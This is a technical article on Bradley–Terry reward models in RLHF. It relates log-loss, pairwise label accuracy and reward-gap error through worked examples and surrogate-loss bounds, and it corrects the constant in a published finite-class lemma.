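# Log-loss, pairwise accuracy and reward error in Bradley–Terry reward models

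## How reward models are fitted and the numbers used to judge them

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that gives a numerical score to response y to prompt x. Language model developers use reward models because they have no formula for a good answer, but people can usually pick the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make many such choices, a neural network learns scores that reproduce them, and developers then use the scores to train a language model. Researchers measure the quality of the scores in several ways, and the measures that theorists mostly prove bounds on differ from those that developers mostly report.

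### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained and used a reward model for InstructGPT. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of K responses gave K(K − 1)/2 pairs. OpenAI took a 6-billion-parameter language model, removed its last layer and trained it to output one number for a prompt and a response. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the separate language model that writes the responses (the "policy") towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. A reward model can also be used to select responses without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

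What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. In the account of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every item has a positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks one item over another is its strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to a score gives

P(y1 preferred to y0) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y0)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

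The difference r(x, y1) − r(x, y0) is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and each additional unit multiplies the odds that y1 is preferred by e, about 2.72.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each annotator adds a private bias to the true value of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution. The size of the annotators' noise therefore sets the scale of the true reward r*. A true reward may not exist. For example, if most people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores fits their preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no reward function reproduces the true preferences, the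 best-fitting one depends on the distribution of the responses being compared. The definitions below assume that a true reward exists.

Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. With y_w for the response that the annotator chose and y_l for the other, this is the same as minimizing the log-loss,

L(r) = average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

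Log-loss uses the natural logarithm, so it is measured in nats. When the two responses have equal scores, the loss is log 2, or 0.693 nats. It is 0.049 nats when the chosen response scores 3 higher than the other and 3.049 nats when it scores 3 lower, so a few pairs ranked wrongly by a wide margin can dominate the average.

A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast this with chatbot leaderboards, where more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models are enough to estimate each model's score directly. A reward model instead has to generalize from some texts to others through their features, which is why most guarantees in the field concern averages over pairs and not the score of any one response.

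### What the comparisons leave open

Add to r any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y0) = r(x, y1) + c(x) − r(x, y0) − c(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y0).

The preference probability and the log-loss depend only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes neither. OpenAI used this freedom to shift its reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations had a mean score of 0.

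The shift c(x) does not harm policy training either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the usual objective of reward minus β times the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the policy and a reference policy π_ref. The best policy gives response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

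The prompt-level offset c(x) matters when scores are compared across prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) kept the top-scoring 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the mean score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. The subtraction left the order within every prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the kept responses fell for all six of the main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A low log-loss does not show that scores are comparable across prompts, because adding the same offset to every score for a prompt leaves the log-loss unchanged. Best-of-N sampling, policy training and the quantities that follow depend only on score gaps within a prompt, so c(x) does not affect them.

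Scale is not free in this way. Doubling every score preserves every order but changes the preference probabilities, and with them the log-loss.

### The quantities and who can compute them

Prompts and response pairs are drawn from the comparison distribution μ. Δ is the reward gap under the model, and Δ* is the gap under r*. In the last row, π is the policy being evaluated, π* is the best policy, and the averages are over prompts and each policy's own responses.

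| Quantity | Formula | Who reports it | Computable from held-out comparisons alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | L(r) | Developers, as a training and validation loss | Yes |
| Excess log-loss | L(r) − L(r*), in expectation over μ | Theorists | No |
| Label accuracy | P[r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l)] + ½ P[equal scores] | Developers and benchmarks | Yes |
| Order agreement | P[sign Δ = sign Δ*] | Theorists; experiments with a known reward | No |
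| Data-weighted reward error | E_μ[(Δ − Δ*)²] | Theorists | No |
| Regret | E[r* under π*] − E[r* under π] | Theorists; experiments with a known reward | No |

The true reward itself has a positive log-loss, because annotators disagree, and excess log-loss subtracts that floor. Write p* = σ(Δ*) and p = σ(Δ). Averaging over the labels leaves

E_μ[p* log(p*/p) + (1 − p*) log((1 − p*)/(1 − p))],

which is the KL divergence between the true and the predicted preference probabilities. It is zero only if the two coincide on essentially every pair that μ produces. Sun and colleagues bound a version that caps the logarithms, since predictions close to 0 or 1 can otherwise make the quantity diverge. A developer with one label per pair does not know the floor. The floor cancels when two models face the same data, though, so held-out log-loss can rank them without revealing how far the better one still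 is from the truth.

Label accuracy is the figure practitioners quote. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as in the table, with half credit for ties, and benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* (2025) also measure accuracy. In an InstructGPT experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of held-out labelers 69.6%.

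Researchers also use "accuracy" to mean order agreement. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it as agreement with the ranking of the ground-truth reward, with no annotator involved. Nobody observes that reward in real preference data, so researchers can measure order agreement only in experiments with a gold reward, a function they treat as the truth.

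A model that orders a pair correctly matches a fresh label with probability σ(|Δ*|), where |Δ*| is the true gap, and one that orders it wrongly does so with probability 1 − σ(|Δ*|). The best possible accuracy is therefore the average of σ(|Δ*|) over μ, and ordering a pair wrongly lowers expected accuracy on that pair by 2σ(|Δ*|) − 1. This is 5 percentage points for a true gap of 0.1 and 90.5 for a true gap of 3. A model whose mistakes all fall on pairs with small true gaps can therefore have poor order agreement but label accuracy close to the best possible.

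Inferring order agreement from label accuracy is harder. Sun and colleagues prove that if label accuracy is at least 1 − δε, order agreement is at least 1 − 4ε − δ, minus a further term for pairs on which annotators are unreliable. It follows that this lower bound can be positive only if label accuracy exceeds 93.75%, far above the InstructGPT figures.

Noise in the training labels can also distort the reward gaps between responses without changing their order. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the training pairs and found no significant effect on accuracy. This is partly because random swaps at that rate lower a preference probability of 73.1% to 59.2%, which still favours the same response but corresponds to a reward gap of 0.37 instead of the true 1.

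Data-weighted reward error measures this distortion directly. For rewards that are linear in d known features, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the distance between the fitted and true parameters in a norm that depends on the data. The square of this distance is the mean of (Δ − Δ*)² over the n compared pairs. It shrinks roughly as d/n, with a factor that depends on the slope constant, the smallest slope of σ over the allowed gaps. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the sum of the same squared differences by a multiple of log(N/δ), where N measures the size of the class of candidate rewards and δ is the allowed failure probability.

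Regret depends on what the policy does with the scores. Zhu and colleagues compute it for the greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest fitted score, while *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) includes the KL penalty and sums regret over successive rounds. Unlike the other measures in the table, regret depends on the responses that the policy produces, which may be very rare in the comparison distribution. Coverage describes how well that distribution represents them. Developers cannot compute regret, so they train the policy and ask people to compare its outputs with those of a baseline. For example, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. Such a win rate shows an improvement over the baseline but not how far the policy is from the best one.

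### One pair with a true gap of 1

Take a single pair in which the true reward of y1 exceeds that of y0 by 1. The Bradley–Terry formula gives σ(1) = 0.731, so 73.1% of annotators choose y1 and 26.9% choose y0. A reward model has to commit to one order. The right order matches 73.1% of fresh labels, and no scoring function can do better. The lowest possible log-loss is

−0.731 log 0.731 − 0.269 log 0.269 = 0.582 nats,

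and a model attains it only with a gap of exactly 1. Here are four models that differ in the gap they give to this pair:

| Model's gap Δ | Log-loss | Excess log-loss | Label accuracy | Order agreement | Squared gap error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0 | 73.1% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.671 | 0.089 | 73.1% | 100% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 0.273 | 73.1% | 100% | 4 |
| −0.1 | 0.718 | 0.135 | 26.9% | 0% | 1.21 |

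The model with a gap of 3 has the best possible accuracy, but its log-loss is worse than a tie would give and worse than that of the model that orders the pair wrongly by a small margin.

No model can reliably reach 100% label accuracy on fresh labels for this pair, and a model that reaches it on its training labels has memorized which annotator happened to answer. Training toward 100% also distorts the fitted reward gap, because if a sample contains only annotators who chose y1, the log-loss on that sample keeps falling as the fitted gap grows without limit, while the true gap remains 1. Something like this may happen in practice. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar gaps to pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs with high agreement, even after training on every annotator's label separately.

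The accuracy ceiling depends on the pairs and on how they are labelled. For a pair with a true reward gap of 5, the ceiling is 99.3%. For the pair above, it rises from 73.1% to 82.2% if three independent annotators vote and the dataset records the majority choice.

Developers often compare a model's label accuracy with the rate at which annotators agree with one another, which was 72.6% for InstructGPT's training labelers. The best possible accuracy can be higher than this rate. Two independent annotators agree with probability p*² + (1 − p*)², which is only 60.7% on the pair with a gap of 1. Across a dataset, an agreement rate of 72.6% is compatible with a best possible accuracy between 72.6%, if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and 83.6%, if all pairs are equally hard. A reward model with 72.4% label accuracy could therefore be close to the best possible accuracy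 or about eleven points below it, assuming that the test pairs resemble those used to measure the labelers' agreement.

If the excess log-loss on a single pair is small enough, Δ must be close to Δ* for that pair, which is enough to control the other quantities. A small average over μ doesn't guarantee this for every pair. When the gaps are bounded, a gross error on one pair in ten thousand barely changes the average, yet a policy trained on the scores may learn to produce the overrated response all the time. The question is therefore which of the other quantities must be small when a theorem guarantees that one of them is, under what conditions, and how much weaker the resulting guarantees are.

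## Proofs that link log-loss to pairwise accuracy

A reward model with small excess log-loss must have label accuracy close to the best possible. The proof takes a few lines and works for any scoring function. The converse is false, because a model can put every pair in the right order and still have an arbitrarily large log-loss.

### From log-loss to accuracy

For a single pair, let q = σ(Δ*) be the probability that an annotator prefers y1. As the previous section showed, ordering the pair wrongly lowers expected accuracy by |2q − 1|.

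The mistake also has a minimum cost in log-loss. As a function of the model's gap Δ, the expected log-loss on the pair is convex and lowest at Δ = Δ*. If Δ has the wrong sign, moving it towards 0 lowers the loss, and at Δ = 0 the loss is log 2. A model that orders the pair wrongly therefore has a loss above log 2. The true reward has a loss of

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q),

which is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The excess log-loss on a wrongly ordered pair is thus at least log 2 − H(q).

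It remains to compare log 2 − H(q) with |2q − 1|. The entropy peaks at log 2 when q = ½, and its second derivative, −1/(q(1 − q)), is never above −4. The curve therefore lies on or below the parabola log 2 − 2(q − ½)², which gives

log 2 − H(q) ≥ ½(2q − 1)².

The accuracy shortfall is the best possible accuracy minus the model's own label accuracy. It equals the average over μ of a quantity that is |2q − 1| on wrongly ordered pairs and 0 on the others. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the squared shortfall is at most twice the excess log-loss:

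accuracy shortfall ≤ √(2 × excess log-loss).

Ties do not break the argument, because a tie costs only half as much accuracy and still costs log 2 − H(q) in log-loss.

The square root makes this a weak guarantee at realistic values. An excess of 0.02 nats allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points, and 0.005 nats allows up to 10. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 1 point, the excess must be below 0.00005 nats.

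A more careful proof would give similar figures. Suppose annotators split 55 to 45 on every pair and the model scores the less popular response very slightly higher. Its label accuracy is 45% when 55% is possible, and its excess log-loss is 0.005 nats. With a 60–40 split, accuracy falls 20 points short and the excess log-loss is 0.020 nats.

Order agreement is 0% in both examples. It stays at 0% as the split approaches 50–50, while the excess log-loss falls towards zero. So a small excess log-loss does not guarantee any order agreement without an assumption about how evenly annotators divide.

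### The general theory of surrogate losses

The same problem arises throughout machine learning. Developers want a classifier that makes few mistakes, but the number of mistakes is hard to minimize directly because it jumps as the parameters change. They usually minimize a smoother "surrogate" loss instead. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows what a small surrogate loss guarantees about the number of mistakes.

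Their theorem covers any non-negative loss φ applied to the margin, which for a reward model is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the other. They define a function ψ(θ) from the least excess surrogate loss that a wrong decision can incur when it costs θ in accuracy, and prove that

ψ(accuracy shortfall) ≤ excess surrogate loss.

They also prove that no better inequality of this form exists. For every θ between 0 and 1, they construct a problem in which the shortfall is exactly θ and the excess loss is as close to ψ(θ) as desired. When φ is convex, the inequality is informative exactly when φ has a negative slope at zero, and ψ(θ) equals φ(0) minus the lowest expected loss attainable when q = (1 + θ)/2. For the log-loss this is log 2 − H((1 + θ)/2), the same expression derived above. Solving for θ at an excess of 0.02 nats gives 19.9 points, so the simpler square-root formula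 is almost as tight.

For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), Bartlett and colleagues find ψ(θ) = θ, so an excess of 0.005 allows an accuracy shortfall of only half a percentage point. But the hinge loss doesn't capture the strength of preferences, because its best gap is 1 in favour of the more popular response whether 60% or 95% of annotators prefer it. It also can't always be minimised on every pair at once. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the ideal gap is 1 for all three pairs, but the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so no set of scores reaches zero excess on all three. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-loss avoids this conflict because the true reward minimises it on every pair.

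Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, apply the theorem to ranking by treating each pair of items as one object to classify. Their bound for log-loss has the same square-root order, but a different constant because they use base-2 logarithms. Their learner compares every item in the sample with every other, whereas preference datasets usually compare each response only once. The inequality holds in both cases because it applies to averages over any distribution of pairs.

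For a bounded class of scoring functions of limited complexity, their bound on the estimation part of the excess loss shrinks as 1/√n with n items. Taking the square root gives a bound on the accuracy shortfall that shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving that bound takes sixteen times as much data. Actual learning can be much faster than this worst case.

*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) states the pairwise bound with the constant used here. It also covers data in which each item has its own label, good or bad. If a model is trained with log-loss on single items, the rate at which it misorders good–bad pairs exceeds the best ranking's rate by at most √(excess log-loss)/(√2 p(1 − p)), where p is the share of good items. When half the items are good, this bound is 2.83 times the square root of the excess log-loss, twice the pairwise bound.

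That result is relevant to a proposal by Sun and colleagues, who train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison from that response alone, then use the classifier's output as a reward. But Agarwal's bound is about pairs of independently labelled items, so it does not directly cover two responses from one comparison, where one label determines the other.

All these bounds measure excess loss against the true preference probabilities, not against the best model the architecture can represent. The difference matters if the architecture is too simple. Suppose a reward model can only multiply a response's length by a constant. In 70% of pairs, one response is longer by 1 unit and 60% of annotators prefer it. In the other 30%, one response is longer by 0.2 units and only 5% prefer it. The log-loss is lowest for a positive constant because the first group has the larger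 differences in length. The fitted model therefore always favours the longer response and has a label accuracy of 43.5%, whereas a negative constant would give 56.5%.

The square-root bound still holds here, because even the best-fitting constant leaves an excess log-loss of about 0.16 nats. But minimizing log-loss selects the less accurate of the two available orders. Large neural networks are far more flexible than this model, though nobody can directly measure how much of their remaining loss comes from preferences they fail to represent.

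### How annotator noise changes the guarantee

The worst cases for the square-root bound are pairs on which annotators are almost evenly divided. A mistake on such a pair lowers accuracy slightly and raises log-loss even less, so a model with a small excess log-loss can still make many mistakes. If every true gap exceeds some minimum, each mistake adds at least a fixed amount of log-loss. The table shows what an excess of 0.005 nats allows in that case.

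| Smallest true gap | Accuracy lost per mistake, at least | Log-loss added per mistake, at least | Largest accuracy shortfall | Largest share of pairs misordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 points | 0.001 nats | 10.0 points | 100% |
| 0.5 | 24.5 points | 0.030 nats | 4.0 points | 16.5% |
| 1 | 46.2 points | 0.111 nats | 2.1 points | 4.5% |
| 3 | 90.5 points | 0.502 nats | 0.9 points | 1.0% |

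Real datasets are unlikely to have a minimum reward gap, because two samples from the same language model are often about equally good. Sun and colleagues analyse a case in which the true rewards of a model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. If those rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the gap between two responses has a variance of 2, and about 72.5% of the labels from Bradley–Terry annotators favour the truly better response. An excess log-loss of 0.005 nats lowers accuracy most if the reward model misorders every pair with a true gap below about 0.61. Its accuracy on the labels is then 5 points below the maximum, which is half the shortfall the general bound allows, but it misorders about a third of all pairs.

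Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version of this improvement. If the share of pairs with q within ε of ½ is at most a constant times ε^b, then the shortfall is at most a constant times the excess log-loss raised to the power (1 + b)/(2 + b). When b = 0, the power is ½, which gives the square root again. The normal example has b = 1 and a power of 2/3. A minimum gap corresponds to the limit of large b, where the bound becomes proportional to the excess. The better rate applies even if the developer doesn't know b, but calculating a guarantee requires knowing both b and the constant.

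### Why high accuracy does not imply low log-loss

Suppose that every compared pair has a true gap of 1, as in the worked example of the previous section. The true reward has a label accuracy of 73.1% and a log-loss of 0.582 nats. Now multiply every score by 5. The order of every pair is unchanged, so accuracy stays at 73.1%, but the log-loss becomes

0.731 × log(1 + e^−5) + 0.269 × log(1 + e^5) = 1.351 nats.

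This is almost twice the 0.693 loss of a model that gives every response the same score. The scaled model assigns a probability of 99.3% to the more popular response, but 26.9% of annotators choose the other one. Any multiplier above about 2.2 raises the loss above 0.693, even though the model still orders the responses perfectly. For a large multiplier c, the loss grows without limit, as 0.269c.

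Dividing the scores has a much smaller effect. At a tenth of the true scale, the log-loss is 0.671 nats, and further shrinking raises it to at most 0.693. Understating every preference therefore raises the log-loss by at most 0.111 nats in this example, while overstating them can increase it without limit.

The model with the lower log-loss can therefore be the less accurate one, even when neither model is extreme. Suppose the true reward gap is 1 on every pair. A model that doubles the true reward has a log-loss of 0.665 nats and the best possible accuracy. A model that gives the correct gap on 90% of pairs and a gap of −0.1 on the rest has a lower log-loss, 0.596 nats, but it misorders a tenth of the pairs and its accuracy is 68.5%.

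Clémençon and colleagues note that applying any strictly increasing transformation to an optimal score, such as multiplying it by a positive constant, leaves it optimal for ranking. If all comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, the transformation can differ between prompts. Suppose three responses have true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the model scores them 0, 0.01 and 10. The model orders every pair correctly, but if the three pairs are equally common, its log-loss is 1.523 nats, compared with 0.510 for the true reward.

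A developer can repair a uniform scale error by fitting one multiplier on held-out comparisons, a simple form of calibration. This doesn't fully repair a distorted score like the one above. The best single multiplier lowers its loss to 0.559 nats, still 0.049 above the floor, because no multiplier can make gaps of 0.01 and 9.99 equal.

### What held-out comparisons can establish

The square-root bound requires an upper limit on excess log-loss. When the annotators' noise is unknown, comparing two models' held-out losses gives only a lower limit on the excess of the worse model. Ignoring sampling error, if model A has a held-out log-loss of 0.62 nats and model B has 0.60, A's excess is at least 0.02. B's excess could be zero or 0.2, so the comparison gives no guarantee about B's accuracy.

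Having several annotators label the same pairs narrows the range for the lowest possible log-loss. If two independent annotators agree at a rate a, the average of (2q − 1)² over the pairs is 2a − 1. For InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6%, the lowest possible log-loss is between 0.380 nats, if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, and 0.446 nats, if all pairs are equally hard. This 0.066-nat range is thirteen times the excess log-loss that allows a 10-point shortfall in accuracy. Estimating the whole distribution of q across pairs would determine the lowest possible log-loss, but that takes many labels per pair.

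Excess log-loss is therefore mainly useful in theorems, where a proof can bound it using the sample size and the complexity of the reward class. For a trained reward model, measuring label accuracy directly on held-out pairs is more informative than using the loss to bound that accuracy.

### The case for judging a reward model by order alone

Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy is the right target because a reward model exists to pick good responses, and picking the best one requires only ranking the responses correctly. Similarly, developers use neural-network classifiers for their accuracy even though their probabilities are often overconfident. On this view, the Bradley–Terry loss solves a harder problem than necessary by estimating how strongly annotators prefer each response.

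They call their target "order consistency", meaning that the learned reward orders any two prompt–response pairs as the true reward does, even when the prompts differ. Such a reward is a strictly increasing transformation of the true reward. Best-of-N sampling only needs the correct order among responses to the same prompt. Because the true order is unobserved, they propose maximizing agreement with the annotators instead, but their guarantee for this step (see the previous section) requires far higher label accuracy than InstructGPT's reward models reached.

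Their experiments support part of the argument. They used existing reward models as the gold reward, generated noisy labels from them and trained new reward models on responses from six language models. They then measured the gold reward of the response each new model selected from 500. The classifiers trained on single responses generally selected better responses than the Bradley–Terry models, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. A reward model can evidently be good at selection without being trained to predict pairwise preference probabilities. The comparison does not show that held-out accuracy would have identified the better selector.

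Some uses of a reward model also need more than the correct order. In the earlier example, responses with true rewards 0, 1 and 2 receive scores of 0, 0.01 and 10. A policy that always gives the middle response has an average true reward of 1 and an average score of 0.01. A policy that gives the best response a quarter of the time and the worst response otherwise has an average true reward of only 0.5, but an average score of 2.5. Best-of-N sampling would still choose correctly among the three responses, but a method that compares average scores can favour the worse policy. With a KL penalty, multiplying all scores by 5 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the penalty's weight β by 5, so an error in scale alone changes the result unless the developer retunes β. The gaps between scores also affect training speed. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward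 model can make training arbitrarily slow if its scores vary too little.

Even for selection, a reward model must correctly order the responses that the developer is selecting from, and average accuracy may not show whether it does. Suppose that a reward model ranks 500 responses to a prompt perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. It misorders 499 of the 124,750 possible pairs, so its order agreement on random pairs is 99.6%, but best-of-500 sampling returns the worst response every time. To guarantee from order agreement alone that the selected response is among the true best 50, a developer would need an agreement above 99.96%. Average accuracy does not distinguish this kind of error from mistakes that are spread evenly over the pairs or confined to responses of similar quality, which would do far less damage.

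The test pairs may also be unrepresentative of how the reward model is used. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues point out that benchmarks use a fixed collection of prompts and responses, whereas policy training applies the reward model to the current policy's responses to its training prompts. Best-of-N sampling applies it to responses to users' prompts. If these prompts and responses differ substantially from the benchmark's, high benchmark accuracy may be misleading. The square-root bound has the same limitation because it converts an average over the comparison distribution into another average over that distribution.

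## Proofs that link log-loss to errors in reward gaps

Log-loss depends on the size of the model's reward gaps as well as their sign, so it constrains the gaps more directly than label accuracy does. If no gap can exceed R, the excess log-loss and the data-weighted reward error bound each other up to constant factors. One factor is always 8, but the other grows roughly as e^R, so the guarantee is weak when the data include pairs on which nearly all annotators agree.

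### A bound in both directions

For a pair with true gap Δ*, a model with gap Δ has an expected log-loss of

ℓ(Δ) = −σ(Δ*) log σ(Δ) − σ(−Δ*) log σ(−Δ).

The first derivative is σ(Δ) − σ(Δ*), the predicted preference probability minus the true one, and it is zero when Δ = Δ*. The second derivative is σ′(Δ) = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), the slope of the logistic function. This slope is ¼ at a gap of 0 and falls towards 0 on either side. If both gaps lie between −R and R, the slope between them is never below the slope constant κ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^−R). The loss curve therefore lies between two parabolas that touch it at Δ*:

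(κ/2)(Δ − Δ*)² ≤ excess log-loss ≤ (1/8)(Δ − Δ*)².

For the earlier pair, the true gap is 1 and the model's gap is 3, so the squared error is 4. With R = 3, the bound puts the excess log-loss between 0.09 and 0.5 nats, and the actual excess is 0.273.

Averaging both inequalities over the comparison distribution gives

8 × excess log-loss ≤ data-weighted reward error ≤ (2/κ) × excess log-loss.

The table lists the guarantees that hold when the excess log-loss is 0.005 nats. For the same excess, the general bound in the previous section allowed an accuracy shortfall of up to 10 points.

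| Largest allowed gap R | Annotators who prefer the better response at that gap | κ | 2/κ | Largest root-mean-square gap error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 10.2 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 301 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 44,057 | 14.8 |

The left-hand inequality makes the root-mean-square error at least 0.20 in every row, so for gaps up to 1, excess log-loss determines the error almost exactly. For gaps up to 10, it constrains the error very little, although the upper bound of 14.8 is loose. On a single pair with a true gap of 10, an excess of 0.005 nats lets the model understate the gap by at most 4.8.

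### What saturation hides

The constant κ is small because the logistic function flattens out. Once nearly every annotator prefers the same response, a further increase in the true gap barely changes the labels. The model's gap is wrong by 5 in each of the following cases.

| True gap | Model's gap | Excess log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.81 nats |
| 5 | 0 | 0.65 nats |
| 5 | 10 | 0.027 nats |
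| 10 | 5 | 0.0064 nats |

The first error adds about 280 times as much log-loss as the last. In the last case, the model predicts that 99.3% of annotators will prefer the better response when the true figure is 99.995%, and it takes many comparisons of such pairs to detect the difference. The third and fourth rows differ because an overconfident model incurs a large log-loss on the rare occasions when an annotator prefers the worse response.

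The two-sided bound uses the smallest slope anywhere in the allowed range, which is wasteful if most true gaps are small. A sharper version uses each pair's own slope. The logarithm of σ′ changes by less than 1 when the gap changes by 1, so at a distance t from Δ* the slope is still at least e^−t σ′(Δ*). Integrating twice gives, with d = |Δ − Δ*|,

excess log-loss ≥ σ′(Δ*) × (e^−d + d − 1).

This inequality holds even if the model's gaps are unbounded. The right-hand side is convex in d, so if all true gaps are at most 1, an average excess of 0.005 nats limits the mean absolute gap error to 0.24, however large the model's scores are. If true gaps can reach 10, the bound rises to about 111. Limiting the model's gaps to 10 as well lowers it to the 14.8 in the table, which is still too large to be useful. Clipping the model's scores therefore improves the guarantee but does not make up for a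 wide range in the true reward.

### Why many proofs give a weaker constant

Theorists often reach reward gaps by a longer route. They first show that the predicted preference probabilities p are close to the true ones p*, then convert probabilities into rewards. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives excess log-loss ≥ 2(p − p*)². The logistic function has a slope of at least κ, so |p − p*| ≥ κ|Δ − Δ*|. Together these give

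(Δ − Δ*)² ≤ excess log-loss / (2κ²).

The factor multiplying the excess log-loss rises only from 10.2 to 12.9 for gaps up to 1, but from 301 to 11,313 for gaps up to 5 and from 44,057 to about 243 million for gaps up to 10.

Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound here because it measures distance by the absolute difference between probabilities. Probabilities of 99.3% and 99.995% differ by 0.0066, about as much as 50% and 50.7% do, so the inequality guarantees an excess log-loss of only 0.00009 nats for each pair. That is accurate near 50%. But when the true probability is 99.995% and the model predicts 99.3%, the excess is 0.0064 nats, because the model predicts about 150 times as many dissenting annotators as there are.

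Many proofs pass through the Hellinger distance, whose square is

H² = (√p − √p*)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−p*))².

For the same two probabilities, H² is 0.0056, so it retains most of the information in the log-loss. The total variation distance between two yes-or-no distributions is |p − p*|, and its square is only 0.000044. A proof that replaces H² with this square loses the difference between them, but the replacement is unnecessary. The angle whose sine is √σ(Δ) changes with Δ at a rate of ½√σ′(Δ), so H² ≥ (2κ/π²)(Δ − Δ*)². Bounding the squared error in the reward gap directly by the squared Hellinger distance therefore keeps the dependence at 1/κ.

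### The finite-class lemma

A theorem about training also has to deal with sampling error, since the fitted reward minimizes the log-loss on a finite dataset and not its expectation. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* handles this with a lemma about a finite class of N candidate reward functions, one of which is the truth. Every reward lies between 0 and 1. If r̂ is the candidate that makes n recorded choices most probable, the lemma states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

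sum of (Δ̂ − Δ*)² over the n pairs ≤ 2e log(N/δ).

The idea of the proof is that a candidate reward far from the true reward is unlikely to fit the labels better than the true reward does. For a fixed candidate, the proof divides the probability the candidate gives each label by the label's probability under the true reward. The expected square root of this ratio is 1 − H²/2, which is at most e^(−H²/2). Over n comparisons, the product of the square roots has expected value at most e^(−S/2), where S is the sum of H² over the pairs.

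By Markov's inequality, the chance that this product is more than N/δ times its expected value is at most δ/N. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's product exceeds (N/δ)e^(−S/2). The fitted candidate makes the data at least as probable as the true reward does, so its product is at least 1 and S ≤ 2 log(N/δ). Since H² is at least (p − p*)², the squared errors in the preference probabilities also sum to at most 2 log(N/δ).

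*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives log(N/δ) at this point, omitting the factor of 2 that the square root introduces. The proof makes a larger error in its final step, where it multiplies the squared probability error by 2e instead of (2e)². For gaps up to 1, the slope of σ is at least 1/(2e), or 0.184, so a gap error is at most 2e times the corresponding probability error, and squaring both sides also squares the 2e. With both corrections, the bound becomes 8e² log(N/δ), or about 59 log(N/δ), instead of the printed 5.4 log(N/δ).

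The printed bound is false as well as unproved. Suppose there are two candidates, the truth with a gap of 0 and a rival with a gap of 0.5, and annotators compare the same pair 84 times. For δ = 0.05, the lemma limits the sum of squared errors to 20.1. Choosing the rival gives a sum of 84 × 0.25 = 21, and maximum likelihood chooses it whenever at least 48 of the 84 labels favour the response to which the rival gives the higher reward. Because the true gap is 0, each label is equally likely to favour either response, so this happens 11.5% of the time, more than twice the 5% the lemma allows. The corrected limit is 218, well above 21, the largest sum possible in this example.

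*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) repeats the lemma with the same constant and uses it to set an exploration bonus, which its algorithm adds to a response's estimated reward when that estimate is uncertain. Under the corrected lemma, the bonus should be about 3.3 times as large before it is capped at 1. Neither correction changes how the error shrinks with the number of comparisons, so the rates in the two papers' policy guarantees can still hold with larger constants.

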